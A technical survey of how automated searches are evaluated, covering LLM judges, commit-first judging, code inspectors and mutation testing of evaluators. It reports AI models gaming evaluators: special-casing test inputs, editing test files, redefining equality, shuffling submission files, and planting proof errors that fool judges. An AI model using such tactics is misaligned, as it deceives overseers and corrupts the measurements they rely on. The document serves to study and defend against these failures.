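Random labels hide a system's name but not its style. In one published example, the version without a profile defends the character's university politely and in general terms, while the full system tells a visitor that she knows nothing about its physics department. A judge could easily learn to tell such versions apart.

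### Where relabelling fails

Relabelling tests whether a candidate has stored the names of the classes, but not whether it has stored which items belong together. Suppose a candidate contains a list that sorts all 60 customer messages into three groups. It can read each group's current name from the examples and score 100% under every permutation, without being able to sort a single new message. A candidate can also exploit a regularity in the inputs. If every billing complaint in the test set ends with the same automatic footer, the candidate can sort by the footer and take the label from the examples. Detecting either exploit requires new or altered items.

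Meta-learning researchers found a similar gap. *Data Augmentation for Meta-Learning* (2020) calls label shuffling commonplace but reports that models still overfit to their training tasks. *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) reports that shuffling helps only briefly, with memorisation almost recovering after a single iteration. A plausible explanation is that the model has remembered the classes and needs only one step to learn their new labels.

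Relabelling also makes the task impossible if the candidate cannot find out the new mapping. This happens if the evaluator permutes the labels in the answer key but not in the examples, in which case every candidate has an expected accuracy of $1/k$. It can also happen when some classes have no examples. With five equally common classes and five examples drawn at random, the chance that every class appears is $5!/5^5$, or about 4%. A candidate can work out one missing label by elimination, but with two missing it has to guess. The evaluator should therefore include at least one example of every class.

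Some labels have meanings that a candidate may legitimately use. Swapping "positive" and "negative" makes "negative" the correct label for praise, and a good sentiment classifier may still label by ordinary meaning despite three examples that contradict it. Neutral labels such as A and B avoid this conflict. But if the finished product will always use "positive" and "negative" in their normal sense, knowing their meaning is part of the task, and there is no reason to shuffle them. Designers need to decide before the search whether the mapping can vary in real use.

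Finally, candidates must not be able to predict or read the permutation, as Gallego found for hidden kernel configurations. If the evaluator reuses a random seed, a candidate can store the whole sequence of permutations. If the billing example always comes first, a candidate with a stored classifier can get the new label from the example's position without reading the message. The evaluator should therefore also shuffle the order of the examples.

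## Language models as judges of candidates

Scoring code can check that a schedule is complete, but it cannot easily check whether an explanation is clear or whether a program follows a written specification. Designers often give these checks to a language-model judge. The candidate's text then becomes part of the judge's input, and anything in it that makes a wrong answer look right can raise the score.

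### How selection finds convincing errors

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's verdicts differ from the truth when a search uses them to select candidates. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent contest problems, then judged them without seeing a correct solution. Hidden unit tests established which programs worked. With one program per problem, the share that the judge passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that worked. When the judge could pick from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

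No prompt asked for convincing errors. When a hard problem has many candidates and all are wrong, even a judge that rarely accepts wrong programs is likely to accept at least one, just as a long search is likely to find a rare exploit. The search then returns a wrong program.

The size of the problem depends on how many candidates are wrong. If a share $a$ of the candidates is correct, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, its pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

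$$(1-a)f - a(1-t) \le 1-a.$$

A judge can therefore overstate results most on hard problems, which are the ones people run long searches on. Zhou came close to this limit by training a model on its own verdicts about school maths questions, in a format that left little room for reasoning. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed.

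Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Three judges accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of the wrong contest programs. With independent errors, all three would accept the same wrong program about 7% of the time, but they did so 16% of the time. The wording of a judge's instructions also strongly affects its verdicts. On the same programs, a Llama judge's pass rate for its chosen programs was 11 percentage points below the true rate with a strict prompt and 72 points above it with a more lenient one.

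Judges are also noisy. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models and found that their scores for the same response varied between runs and bunched near the top of the scale. If a search picks the candidate with the highest of many such scores, its choice will owe much to chance. Averaging several scores for each candidate reduces the noise, but it doesn't help with an error that the judge accepts every time.

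### A search against a standard judge

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran an ordinary search against G-Eval, a downloadable judge in the DeepEval software package. Gozel set up G-Eval as its documentation recommends and ran it on Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote candidates for four small Python tasks. Each run produced 96 candidates in 12 rounds of eight, and the best two from each round seeded the next.

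Half of the score came from visible unit tests and half from the judge. Gozel also ran hidden tests on every candidate but did not feed the results into the search. The study counts the candidates that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. The visible tests contribute at most 0.5, so each of these candidates must have received at least 60% of the marks available from the judge.

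One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In the first run, 90 of the 96 candidates scored highly and failed the hidden tests, and in the second run 93 did. The faulty code also merged intervals that do not touch, so (1, 2) and (3, 4) became (1, 4). The visible tests contained no such pair. The judge found the line responsible in one winning program, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks. By the last round the average score was about 0.97, but candidates passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests.

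This error took little searching to find. Only three candidates in the second run avoided it, so at least five of the first eight already had a high score and a hidden failure. The misreading is a natural one, since no whole number lies between 2 and 3, and the generator and judge come from the same company, so they may well share it. The experiment is good evidence that a judge can let a common mistake persist. Zhou's best-of-16 result is better evidence that selection finds errors the judge happens to score highly.

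On a second task, parsing written durations, 37 candidates in one run and 41 in the other scored highly but failed, though both runs ended with fully correct programs. The other two tasks produced no failures, because the generator solved them from the first round. Gozel also tried G-Eval's strict mode, which turns the judge's mark into a pass or fail. That run ended with an average score of 1.0 but a hidden pass rate of 83%.

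### Committing to an answer first

In *commit-first judging*, the judge writes down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and accepts the candidate only if the two match. Zhou tested this on the maths questions. A judge told to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the same model had to state its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in a sample of 128 questions. The judge could see the candidate in both conditions, so hiding it cannot explain the difference.

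The reason is simple. Suppose that the judge chooses its answer independently of the candidate, and that it solves a share $s$ of the problems on which the candidate is wrong. It can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake, so

$$f \le 1 - s.$$

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which makes the limit 7%. The 71.9% is far above that, so under the first set of instructions the judge's "own" solution must have depended on the answer it was reading.

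Gozel repeated the searches with a judge that solved each task once, before any scoring. The table shows the results for the two tasks that had produced failures, with two runs per row.

| Task and judge | High scores that failed the hidden tests, out of 96 | Hidden pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, G-Eval | 90 and 93 | 67% in both |
| Intervals, commit-first | 0 and 0 | 100% in both |
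| Durations, G-Eval | 37 and 41 | 100% in both |
| Durations, commit-first | 50 and 75 | 96% in one, 67% in the other |

The zeros mean only that no faulty program reached 0.8, presumably because a program that disagrees with the judge's answer loses most of the judge's half of the score. There may still have been faulty programs with lower scores.

On the duration task, the judge's own answer was wrong because its parser accepted malformed strings that the specification rules out. A correct program would therefore disagree with it and lose marks. In the worse of the two runs, the average score reached 0.99 while the programs passed 67% of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's own answer. Gozel plausibly suggests that the search had settled on the judge's mistake. The matching percentages are weak evidence for this, though, because the task seems to have only three hidden tests,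 and any program that fails exactly one of them passes 67%.

Commit-first judging has another drawback in a search for something new, because a judge that accepts only its own answer rejects any solution better than its own. People can often recognise a better solution than they could have written, and the G-Eval runs on durations suggest that a judge sometimes can too, since those runs ended with correct programs that the judge could not write. Commit-first judging suits problems with one right answer that a program can compare exactly, such as a number.

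Programs are harder to match, because two correct ones rarely have the same text. In Zhou's contest problems, committing first cut the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 points to 23, a much smaller improvement than on the maths questions. Running the judge's program and the candidate on the same random inputs would compare them more exactly, and any input on which their outputs differ would be worth checking by hand.

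### Testing the judge before using it

Commit-first judging depends on the judge's ability, so it makes sense to measure it beforehand. Gozel asked each judge model to solve each task three times and scored the answers on the hidden tests. This cost about 15 pence for Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus solved the interval task once in three attempts, Haiku solved it every time, and neither solved the duration task.

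Haiku was also the better judge of intervals. With G-Eval's usual settings, only 4 of 96 candidates scored highly but failed the hidden tests, and the run ended with correct programs. The larger, more expensive model is therefore not always the safer judge, although this comparison rests on a single run with Haiku.

Gozel concludes that the test predicts where commit-first judging will help and where it will backfire. The duration task fits this well. The interval task fits less well. The judge solved it in only one of three attempts, so it seemed a poor choice for commit-first judging, yet both runs succeeded. Only one of those runs recorded the judge's committed answer, which happened to be right. If the judge's true success rate were one in three, both runs would start from a right answer only one time in nine. But three attempts are far too few to estimate that rate, since one success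 in three is compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 91%.

Zhou provides firmer support for the idea itself, comparing judges of different sizes on the same 1,920 contest programs. Committing to its own solution first helped the 8-billion-parameter judge, and a judge nearly twice that size did no better. Committing first made the smallest judge worse, raising its gap from 59 points to 64, because most of its solutions were wrong.

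This check requires trustworthy hidden tests, and a designer who has them for the task at hand should also run them on the winning candidate. The check is more useful when tests exist for only a sample of similar tasks. Without any tests, a designer can still ask the judge for several solutions and compare their outputs on random inputs. The outputs will usually differ if the judge is right one time in three, but the comparison will miss a mistake that it makes every time.

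All of Gozel's results come from four small tasks, one generator and judges from one company, with two runs per main condition. They show that both outcomes can happen, but not how often either would occur in larger searches.

### What evaluation software provides

Gozel also examined 27 default judge configurations in eight widely used evaluation frameworks, including DeepEval, LangChain, OpenAI Evals and MLflow. Three were for subjective tasks, where committing to an answer has no clear meaning. None of the other 24 used commit-first judging.

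Nine of the 24 default templates told the judge to work through the problem step by step when it could already see the candidate. A similar instruction led Zhou's judge to accept 71.9% of wrong answers. Gozel traced all nine templates to one prompt through a copied typing error. Many teams will have changed the defaults. Gozel is founding a company that assesses evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in finding faults in them, but has published the package versions and file paths needed to check the count.

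Thirteen of the 24 configurations give the judge a reference answer, so the software is better than "none of 24" makes it sound. Where a task has one right answer, a correct reference should help the judge at least as much as its own attempt would. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test in which a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919. Some of that gain comes from simple matching, since a correct answer repeats the reference.

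References can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. In the same paper, a judge checking summaries flagged more correct sentences as errors after seeing a reference summary, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. Commit-first judging would probably have the same weakness, because the judge's own summary is also only one of many good ones. References are also unavailable when the search is trying to solve an unsolved problem.

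### Judges as inspectors of code

Ordinary code can also do the scoring, with a language model checking only for candidates that exploit it. In Vesper, the search system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a second agent reads each program after scoring and flags exploits. It runs on a small model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini. Flagged programs cannot become parents of later candidates.

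The test problem was to pack 26 circles into a unit square, scored by the sum of their radii. The inspector flagged about 8% of the programs written by gpt-5.2-codex, the stronger model, in one set-up and 17% in another, where the agents could consult a database of past attempts. It flagged none of the programs written by gpt-5.1-codex-mini. The paper concludes that more capable models game evaluators more often, but it compares only two models. The inspector was also gpt-5.1-codex-mini, and may have missed the kinds of exploits that model writes.

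Without the inspector, the stronger model's runs recorded scores above $10^{10}$. Such scores are impossible. The circles cannot cover more than the area of the square, so $\pi \sum r_i^2 \le 1$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \le \sqrt{26 \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \le \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88.$$

A one-line range check would have caught these programs. The researchers applied a similar limit of 3 when they reported results from the runs without an inspector.

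The paper states that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but its table of best scores does not support this. The best valid sum without the inspector was 2.636 in both set-ups, while with the inspector it was 2.636 in one and 2.631 in the other. Inspection also used tokens, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs on the same budget. The paper gives no rate of false alarms or misses, and each set-up had only two runs.

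*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes training a model to write machine-learning code. The developers found that, on hard tasks, the model sometimes shuffled the rows of the sample submission file and submitted that. They then had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, check the code before it ran. Code that o3-mini flags never runs and gets a reward of −0.5, lower than any scored program can get.

Inspecting programs before running them saves compute, because some take hours to run, but nobody finds out how a wrongly flagged program would have scored. The developers do not report how often o3-mini flagged a program wrongly or missed an exploit. Because the model trains on the verdicts, it may learn to write exploits that o3-mini does not recognise, much as Zhou's model learned to write errors that its judge accepted. For the shuffled file, a more reliable check is to sort the submitted values and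 compare them with the sorted sample.

### Measured false alarms and misses

Some other studies did measure how often judges are wrong, and their results vary widely. The judge that Gabor and colleagues tried on short contest programs made almost no known errors. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, gave a model the task description, the agent's transcript and the final result for a sample of agent runs, apparently 40 with gaming and 40 without. The model flagged only 35% of the runs with gaming, but 62.5% of the honest ones. A transcript omits much of the relevant evidence, such as which files the scoring process read. Zheng and colleagues' own system, which recorded such events in the testing infrastructure, reached 96% accuracy.

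Zhang and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read 453 GPU kernels that had passed the hidden tests and beaten PyTorch. Both flagged the same six. Manual review found that four were exploits and two were legitimate tuning for the stated input size. One exploit multiplied each number in a large table by the wrong entry of a list. The required output was only an average over random data, so the error barely changed the result and no hidden test caught it.

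Only Claude flagged a further eight kernels, and only GPT-5.5 flagged another 34. Zhang and colleagues count just the kernels that both models flagged, but they say Claude's eight contain incorrect algebra that happened to stay within the test's tolerance, so a search should reject those too. Further testing of every kernel that either model flagged would have covered 48 kernels, about a tenth of the total. Nobody reviewed the 405 that neither model flagged, so the number of misses is unknown. The researchers also removed the test inputs from the prompts for the four exploited problems, and the newly written kernels no longer contained the exploits.

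Language models that inspect candidates detect gaming better when they can compare transcripts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) used 517 agent transcripts that people had checked. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the gaming when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read several together. Exploits that depend on the meaning of the task were harder to detect than those visible in the form of the code. A search always has a candidate's parents and siblings available, so it can easily show them to the inspector for comparison.

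Even 63% is low for this purpose, because a single missed exploit can take over the whole run, while a false alarm usually removes only one candidate from the search. In one of Vesper's set-ups, the inspector flagged an average of 26 programs per run. If an inspector had an independent 10% chance of missing each of 26 exploits, at least one would get through about 94% of the time.

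## Mutation tests of the evaluator

Records of real searches rarely show how many exploits an evaluator missed, because someone would have to check every candidate it accepted. *Mutation testing* avoids this problem by planting faults and counting how many the tests catch. Richard Hamlet proposed it for ordinary software in the late 1970s, as did Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward in 1978. A tester makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a minus sign in place of a plus. The tester then runs the test suite on every mutant. The suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails, and otherwise the mutant survives.

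Some mutants survive because the change makes no difference to what the program does. No test can catch these *equivalent mutants*, so they don't count towards the score:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants caught}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}.$$

### A surviving mutant

Suppose a program has to return the median of an odd-length list without changing the list. It copies the list, sorts the copy and returns the middle entry. The suite has two tests. One supplies the list 1, 2, 3 and checks that the answer is 2 and that the list is unchanged. The other supplies 5, 1, 9 and checks only that the answer is 5.

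| Change to the program | Answer for 1, 2, 3 | Answer for 5, 1, 9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the sorting | 2 | 1 | caught |
| Return the entry after the middle one | 3 | 9 | caught |
| Sort the original list instead of a copy | 2 | 5 | survives |
| Sort from largest to smallest | 2 | 5 | survives |

The third mutant violates the rule about leaving the list unchanged. The suite checks this rule only on a list that is already in order, so sorting has no effect on it. Adding the same check to the second test catches the mutant, because it changes that test's list from 5, 1, 9 to 1, 5, 9. Both tests already ran every line of the program, so measuring how much code they run would not have revealed the gap.

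The fourth mutant is equivalent to the original, since the middle of an odd-length list is the same from either end. Excluding it, the score is 2 out of 3 before the repair and 3 out of 3 after it.

No program can identify every equivalent mutant, because whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable in general. A person usually has to decide which surviving mutants are equivalent, and those decisions can change the score considerably. A suite that catches 80 of 100 mutants scores 80% if none of the survivors are equivalent and 94% if 15 of them are.

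### Known-bad candidates

The simplest mutation test of an evaluator is to give it faulty candidates and check that it rejects them. Gozel did this before using hidden tests to measure how often searches fooled a judge. Gozel wrote 16 broken solutions to the study's programming tasks, with faults such as precomputed answers, suppressed errors and boundary mistakes. The hidden tests rejected 15 of the 16 and accepted the correct reference solutions. This also showed that only the visible tests checked error handling in one task, so Gozel added a hidden check for it.

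The broken solution that survived sorted its input list in place, and the only relevant check used a list that was already sorted, so it couldn't detect the change. But the task's specification never required the list to stay unchanged, so a stronger check would have rejected valid programs. A surviving mutant can therefore point to a gap in the specification rather than in the tests.

Sixteen broken solutions is also a small sample. If they were a random selection of possible faults, catching 15 of them would give a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to almost 100% for the share caught. But Gozel chose them, so the selection was not random.

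Gozel also tested each hidden check separately. A check is *reachable* if some known wrong program fails it while passing every visible test. Twelve of the 13 hidden checks were reachable. Every program passed the other one, the check for an unchanged list. An unreachable check finds nothing that the visible tests would miss, but it can still inflate scores. The faulty interval programs passed two of three hidden checks, or 67%. Without the unreachable check, they would have passed one of two, or 50%.

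An evaluator that rejected everything would catch all known-bad candidates, so the test needs known-good ones too. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) measured both kinds of error in evaluators that four coding agents built from written specifications. Across 291 tasks, the agents' evaluators accepted a faulty program on 18% to 35% of tasks and rejected a correct one on 15% to 27%. They judged both programs correctly on only 45% to 63% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's evaluators caught the faulty program on eight percentage points more tasks than GLM-5.3's, but they also rejected the correct program on eight points more, so comparing only the faults caught would have overstated how good they were.

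In a search, a known-bad candidate should also score lower than a good one. The scheduling benchmark described earlier would have failed this test on a schedule with one transaction missing, because leaving out work raised the score.

### Faults in the evaluator's own code

Altering the evaluator's code tests each of its existing checks, whereas known-bad candidates test only for faults their author thought of. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) applies this method to a program that verifies evidence bundles. A bundle contains an evaluation's result files, a hash of each file and a set of headline figures. The verifier recomputes the figures from the files, and a public registry lists the bundles it accepts.

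An outside engineer had found that the verifier accepted false figures when the result file contained no data, because it had nothing to compare them with. Hill adopted the engineer's repair and found four more weaknesses by hand. In one, the verifier gave any unfamiliar severity label a weight of zero, so capitalising the labels of some failed cases lowered a security system's vulnerability score from 0.45 to 0.

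Hill then listed the 112 statements in the verifier that record a reason for rejecting a bundle, and disabled them one at a time. Hill tested each mutant with 114 unit tests, a valid bundle that it had to accept and 16 tampered bundles that it had to reject. A mutant counted as caught if any of these gave the wrong result.

| State of the verifier and its tests | Rejection statements | Mutants caught | Score |
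|---|---|---|---|
| Before repairing the four weaknesses | 112 | 37 | 0.330 |
| After the repairs, with four more tampered bundles | 119 | 39 | 0.328 |
| After adding 75 tests, one for each original survivor | 119 | 112 | 0.941 |
| A later version with 258 tests (146 statements, three of them excluded) | 143 | 143 | 1.000 |

At the start, two-thirds of the rejection statements could have been deleted without any test failing. After the four weaknesses were repaired, the tests still caught only 37 of the original 112 mutants, and they caught the deletion of only two of the seven rejection statements that the repairs added. The same is likely in a search whose designers patch each exploit as it appears, because a patch does not add tests for the other checks.

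The jump to 0.941 is less impressive than it looks because Hill wrote a test for each surviving mutant, so the score had to rise. The work did show that nearly every rejection statement could fire on some bundle. Hill found two that were dead code and excluded three lines that no bundle could reach. The score also fell whenever new rejection statements were added without tests, so designers should rerun the mutants each time they change an evaluator. This is quick for ordinary code, as Hill's 143 mutants took under six minutes on one Apple M4 computer.

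The tampered bundles by themselves caught only 10 of the original 112 mutants, and could have caught at most 16. A bundle catches a mutant only if the mutant disables the one statement that rejects that bundle, so each bundle can catch at most one mutant. Known-bad candidates are most informative when each contains a single fault, because other checks can reject a candidate with several faults even when one check is broken.

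One of Hill's runs scored 119 out of 119 because the test suite was failing before any mutation, so every mutant counted as caught. A mutation test should start by confirming that the unaltered evaluator passes. PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java, does not run otherwise.

Disabling existing checks cannot reveal a missing one. Three of the four weaknesses in Hill's verifier bypassed rejection statements of kinds that had survived the mutation test, but the fourth came from a missing requirement. After the verifier scored 1.000, the outside engineer showed that it still accepted a bundle with a result file replaced by a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. Hill wrote the verifier, the tests and the mutation tool, so the study is a detailed example rather than evidence of how common such gaps are.

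### Tests that contradict the specification

Mutating the tests shows whether candidates follow the specification or the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests from two programming benchmarks so that no correct program could pass. A *one-off* change replaces one expected answer with a wrong one. A *conflicting* change keeps the right answer and adds a second test that requires a different answer for the same input.

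Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes to the tests. For SWE-bench, a set of faults from real software projects, the researchers checked that the altered tests rejected both the known correct repair and the unrepaired program. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The researchers had no standard solutions for a similar check on LiveCodeBench, the collection of contest problems.

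Even when told to stop and report any faulty test, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some programs special-cased the test inputs. Others changed the test files, counted how often the test called them, or redefined equality so that comparisons always succeeded.

GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks depended heavily on the instructions, ranging from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strictest. The loosest version told the model to pass all the tests, so a model that did so was arguably following instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 also passed over 85% of the tasks when the instructions asked only for a function that met the specification and prohibited changes to the tests.

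Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on altered SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, but also lowered performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved more of that performance and stopped models from editing them, but models could still write code that special-cased the tests. Letting models stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

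Later studies used the same LiveCodeBench tasks with newer models. The table gives results from *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) and *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Altered tests | Runs that exploited them | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | one-off | 39 of 90 (43%) | Ghosh |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | one-off | 5 of 90 (6%) | Ghosh |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | one-off | 2 of 60 (3%) | Ghosh |
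| Qwen3-235B | both kinds | 18 of 197 (9%) | Bobadilla and colleagues |
| Mistral Large 3 | both kinds | 31 of 203 (15%) | Bobadilla and colleagues |

None of the three Claude models passed a conflicting task, so their rates across both kinds of change are half as high. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench. These figures show that the problem persists in recent models and can vary widely between models from one company. They do not establish a trend, because the studies differ in their instructions, tools and number of attempts.

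Even the low rates would matter in a search, as they do for other rare exploits, because selection would favour a single program that fits the faulty test over every correct one.

Tests can also contradict a specification by accident. Biyani and Dvijotham built a system to find such conflicts before an agent attempts the task. One agent, which doesn't see the tests, translates the task description into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Another translates the tests, and Lean then checks whether the two versions are compatible. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system proved a conflict in 51.1% of the altered SWE-bench tasks and wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1%, compared with 39.8% for a language-model judge. However, it was undecided on about a third of the tasks and raised more false alarms than the judge on unaltered ones (6.0% against 2.3%). Its proofs also depend on the accuracy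 of the translations, which a manual audit found faithful in 52 of 60 cases.

### Errors planted in proofs

A judge has no rejection statements to disable, but designers can still test it on work with known errors, such as programs that pass contradictory tests. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to identify such programs, the models caught 86% to 89% of them on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In some of the misses, the program's author had justified the wrong behaviour as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

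Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Strategies To Break Judges*, planted errors in mathematical proofs. One agent inserted a false step into a sound proof and adjusted later lines to match. A second agent checked that the step was wrong. A judge then had to list every error in the proof, however minor, and another agent checked whether the list included the planted one. The first agent made 25 attempts per proof and learned after each whether the judge had caught the error, so the process resembled a search against the judge.

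Another agent summarised the successful methods in a short guide. The researchers tested the guide on different proofs, with three independent reviews of each planted error. GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.5 times as likely to miss errors written with the guide as errors written without it, and Claude Opus 5 was 3.5 times as likely. Judges did best on competition proofs and tended to do worse on research papers.

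One successful error concerned rounding. The proof used a whole number $N = \lceil L \rceil$, which is $L$ rounded up, and the altered version claimed that the rounding made no difference to a certain expression in the limit. In fact, the rounding changes the expression by a factor of about

$$\left(\frac{y}{L}\right)^{\delta}, \qquad \delta = \lceil L \rceil - L.$$

When $y = L/8$ and $\delta$ is close to $1/2$, this factor is about $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$, not 1. The cruder estimate that the proof needed was still true. Missing this error is less serious than accepting a false theorem, but the study's miss rates do not separate the two.

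More reasoning helped only sometimes. Each model reviewed 12 errors it had previously missed, this time at a higher reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol still missed about half, and Claude Opus 5 caught none, although two of its reviews ended without a result. Switching models helped more. Claude caught 30 of 40 selected errors written to fool GPT, and GPT caught 18 of 40 written to fool Claude. Some of the selected errors had never fooled the original judge, so these figures overstate how often a second model would catch an error the first had missed.

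The guides also list the errors that judges reliably catch: reversed inequalities, wrong signs, missing cases and contradictions between steps. These are the easiest faults to plant automatically, so a test of only these faults would overstate a judge's ability. Duplicates can also distort the score, and GPT's 392 valid planted errors included only 270 distinct ones. Language models did most of the checking and could share the judges' blind spots.

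### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

The best evidence that mutants can stand in for real faults comes from a study by Just and colleagues, which Hill summarises. The study covered 357 real faults in five applications. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after allowing for how much code they ran. Common kinds of mutant corresponded to 73% of the real faults, while 17% corresponded to no mutant at all. Deleting a statement, as Hill did, was among the three kinds of change most often linked to real faults.

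Other work in Hill's review is less encouraging. Loise and colleagues reported that standard mutations are unlikely to produce faults like real security vulnerabilities, and designed 15 new kinds of mutation to do so. Schuler and Zeller warned that a test suite can get a high mutation score without checking any results, because many mutants crash. Delcourt and colleagues compared mutation scores with a manual study of six judge set-ups. The two methods agreed on the better set-up in 11 of 15 pairs, which is better than chance but too unreliable for choosing between similar judges.

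Biyani and Dvijotham's system detected up to 73% of the planted conflicts, depending on the model, but only 9 of the 22 real conflicts they collected from public software projects. The sample of real conflicts is small, but the drop is what one would expect if planted faults are easier to find.

Automated search makes the problem harder because it preferentially keeps the faults that its evaluator misses, whereas Just and colleagues studied faults that programmers had made by accident. An evaluator that catches 95% of planted faults can still fail if the search finds one of the other 5%, or an exploit of a kind that nobody planted. Hill's tampered bundles included one whose hash did not match its file. That test did not help with the outside engineer's bundle, which had a correct hash and false figures.

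A published set of mutants also becomes less useful once designers tune an evaluator against it. They can add a check for each known fault, or adjust a judge's instructions until it catches every planted error, without making the evaluator any better at catching other faults. Hill proposes measuring the verifier again with a different kind of mutation, using tests written without that kind in mind. Designers can do the same on a small scale by asking someone else to write a second set of known-bad candidates and not looking at it until they have finished changing the evaluator.
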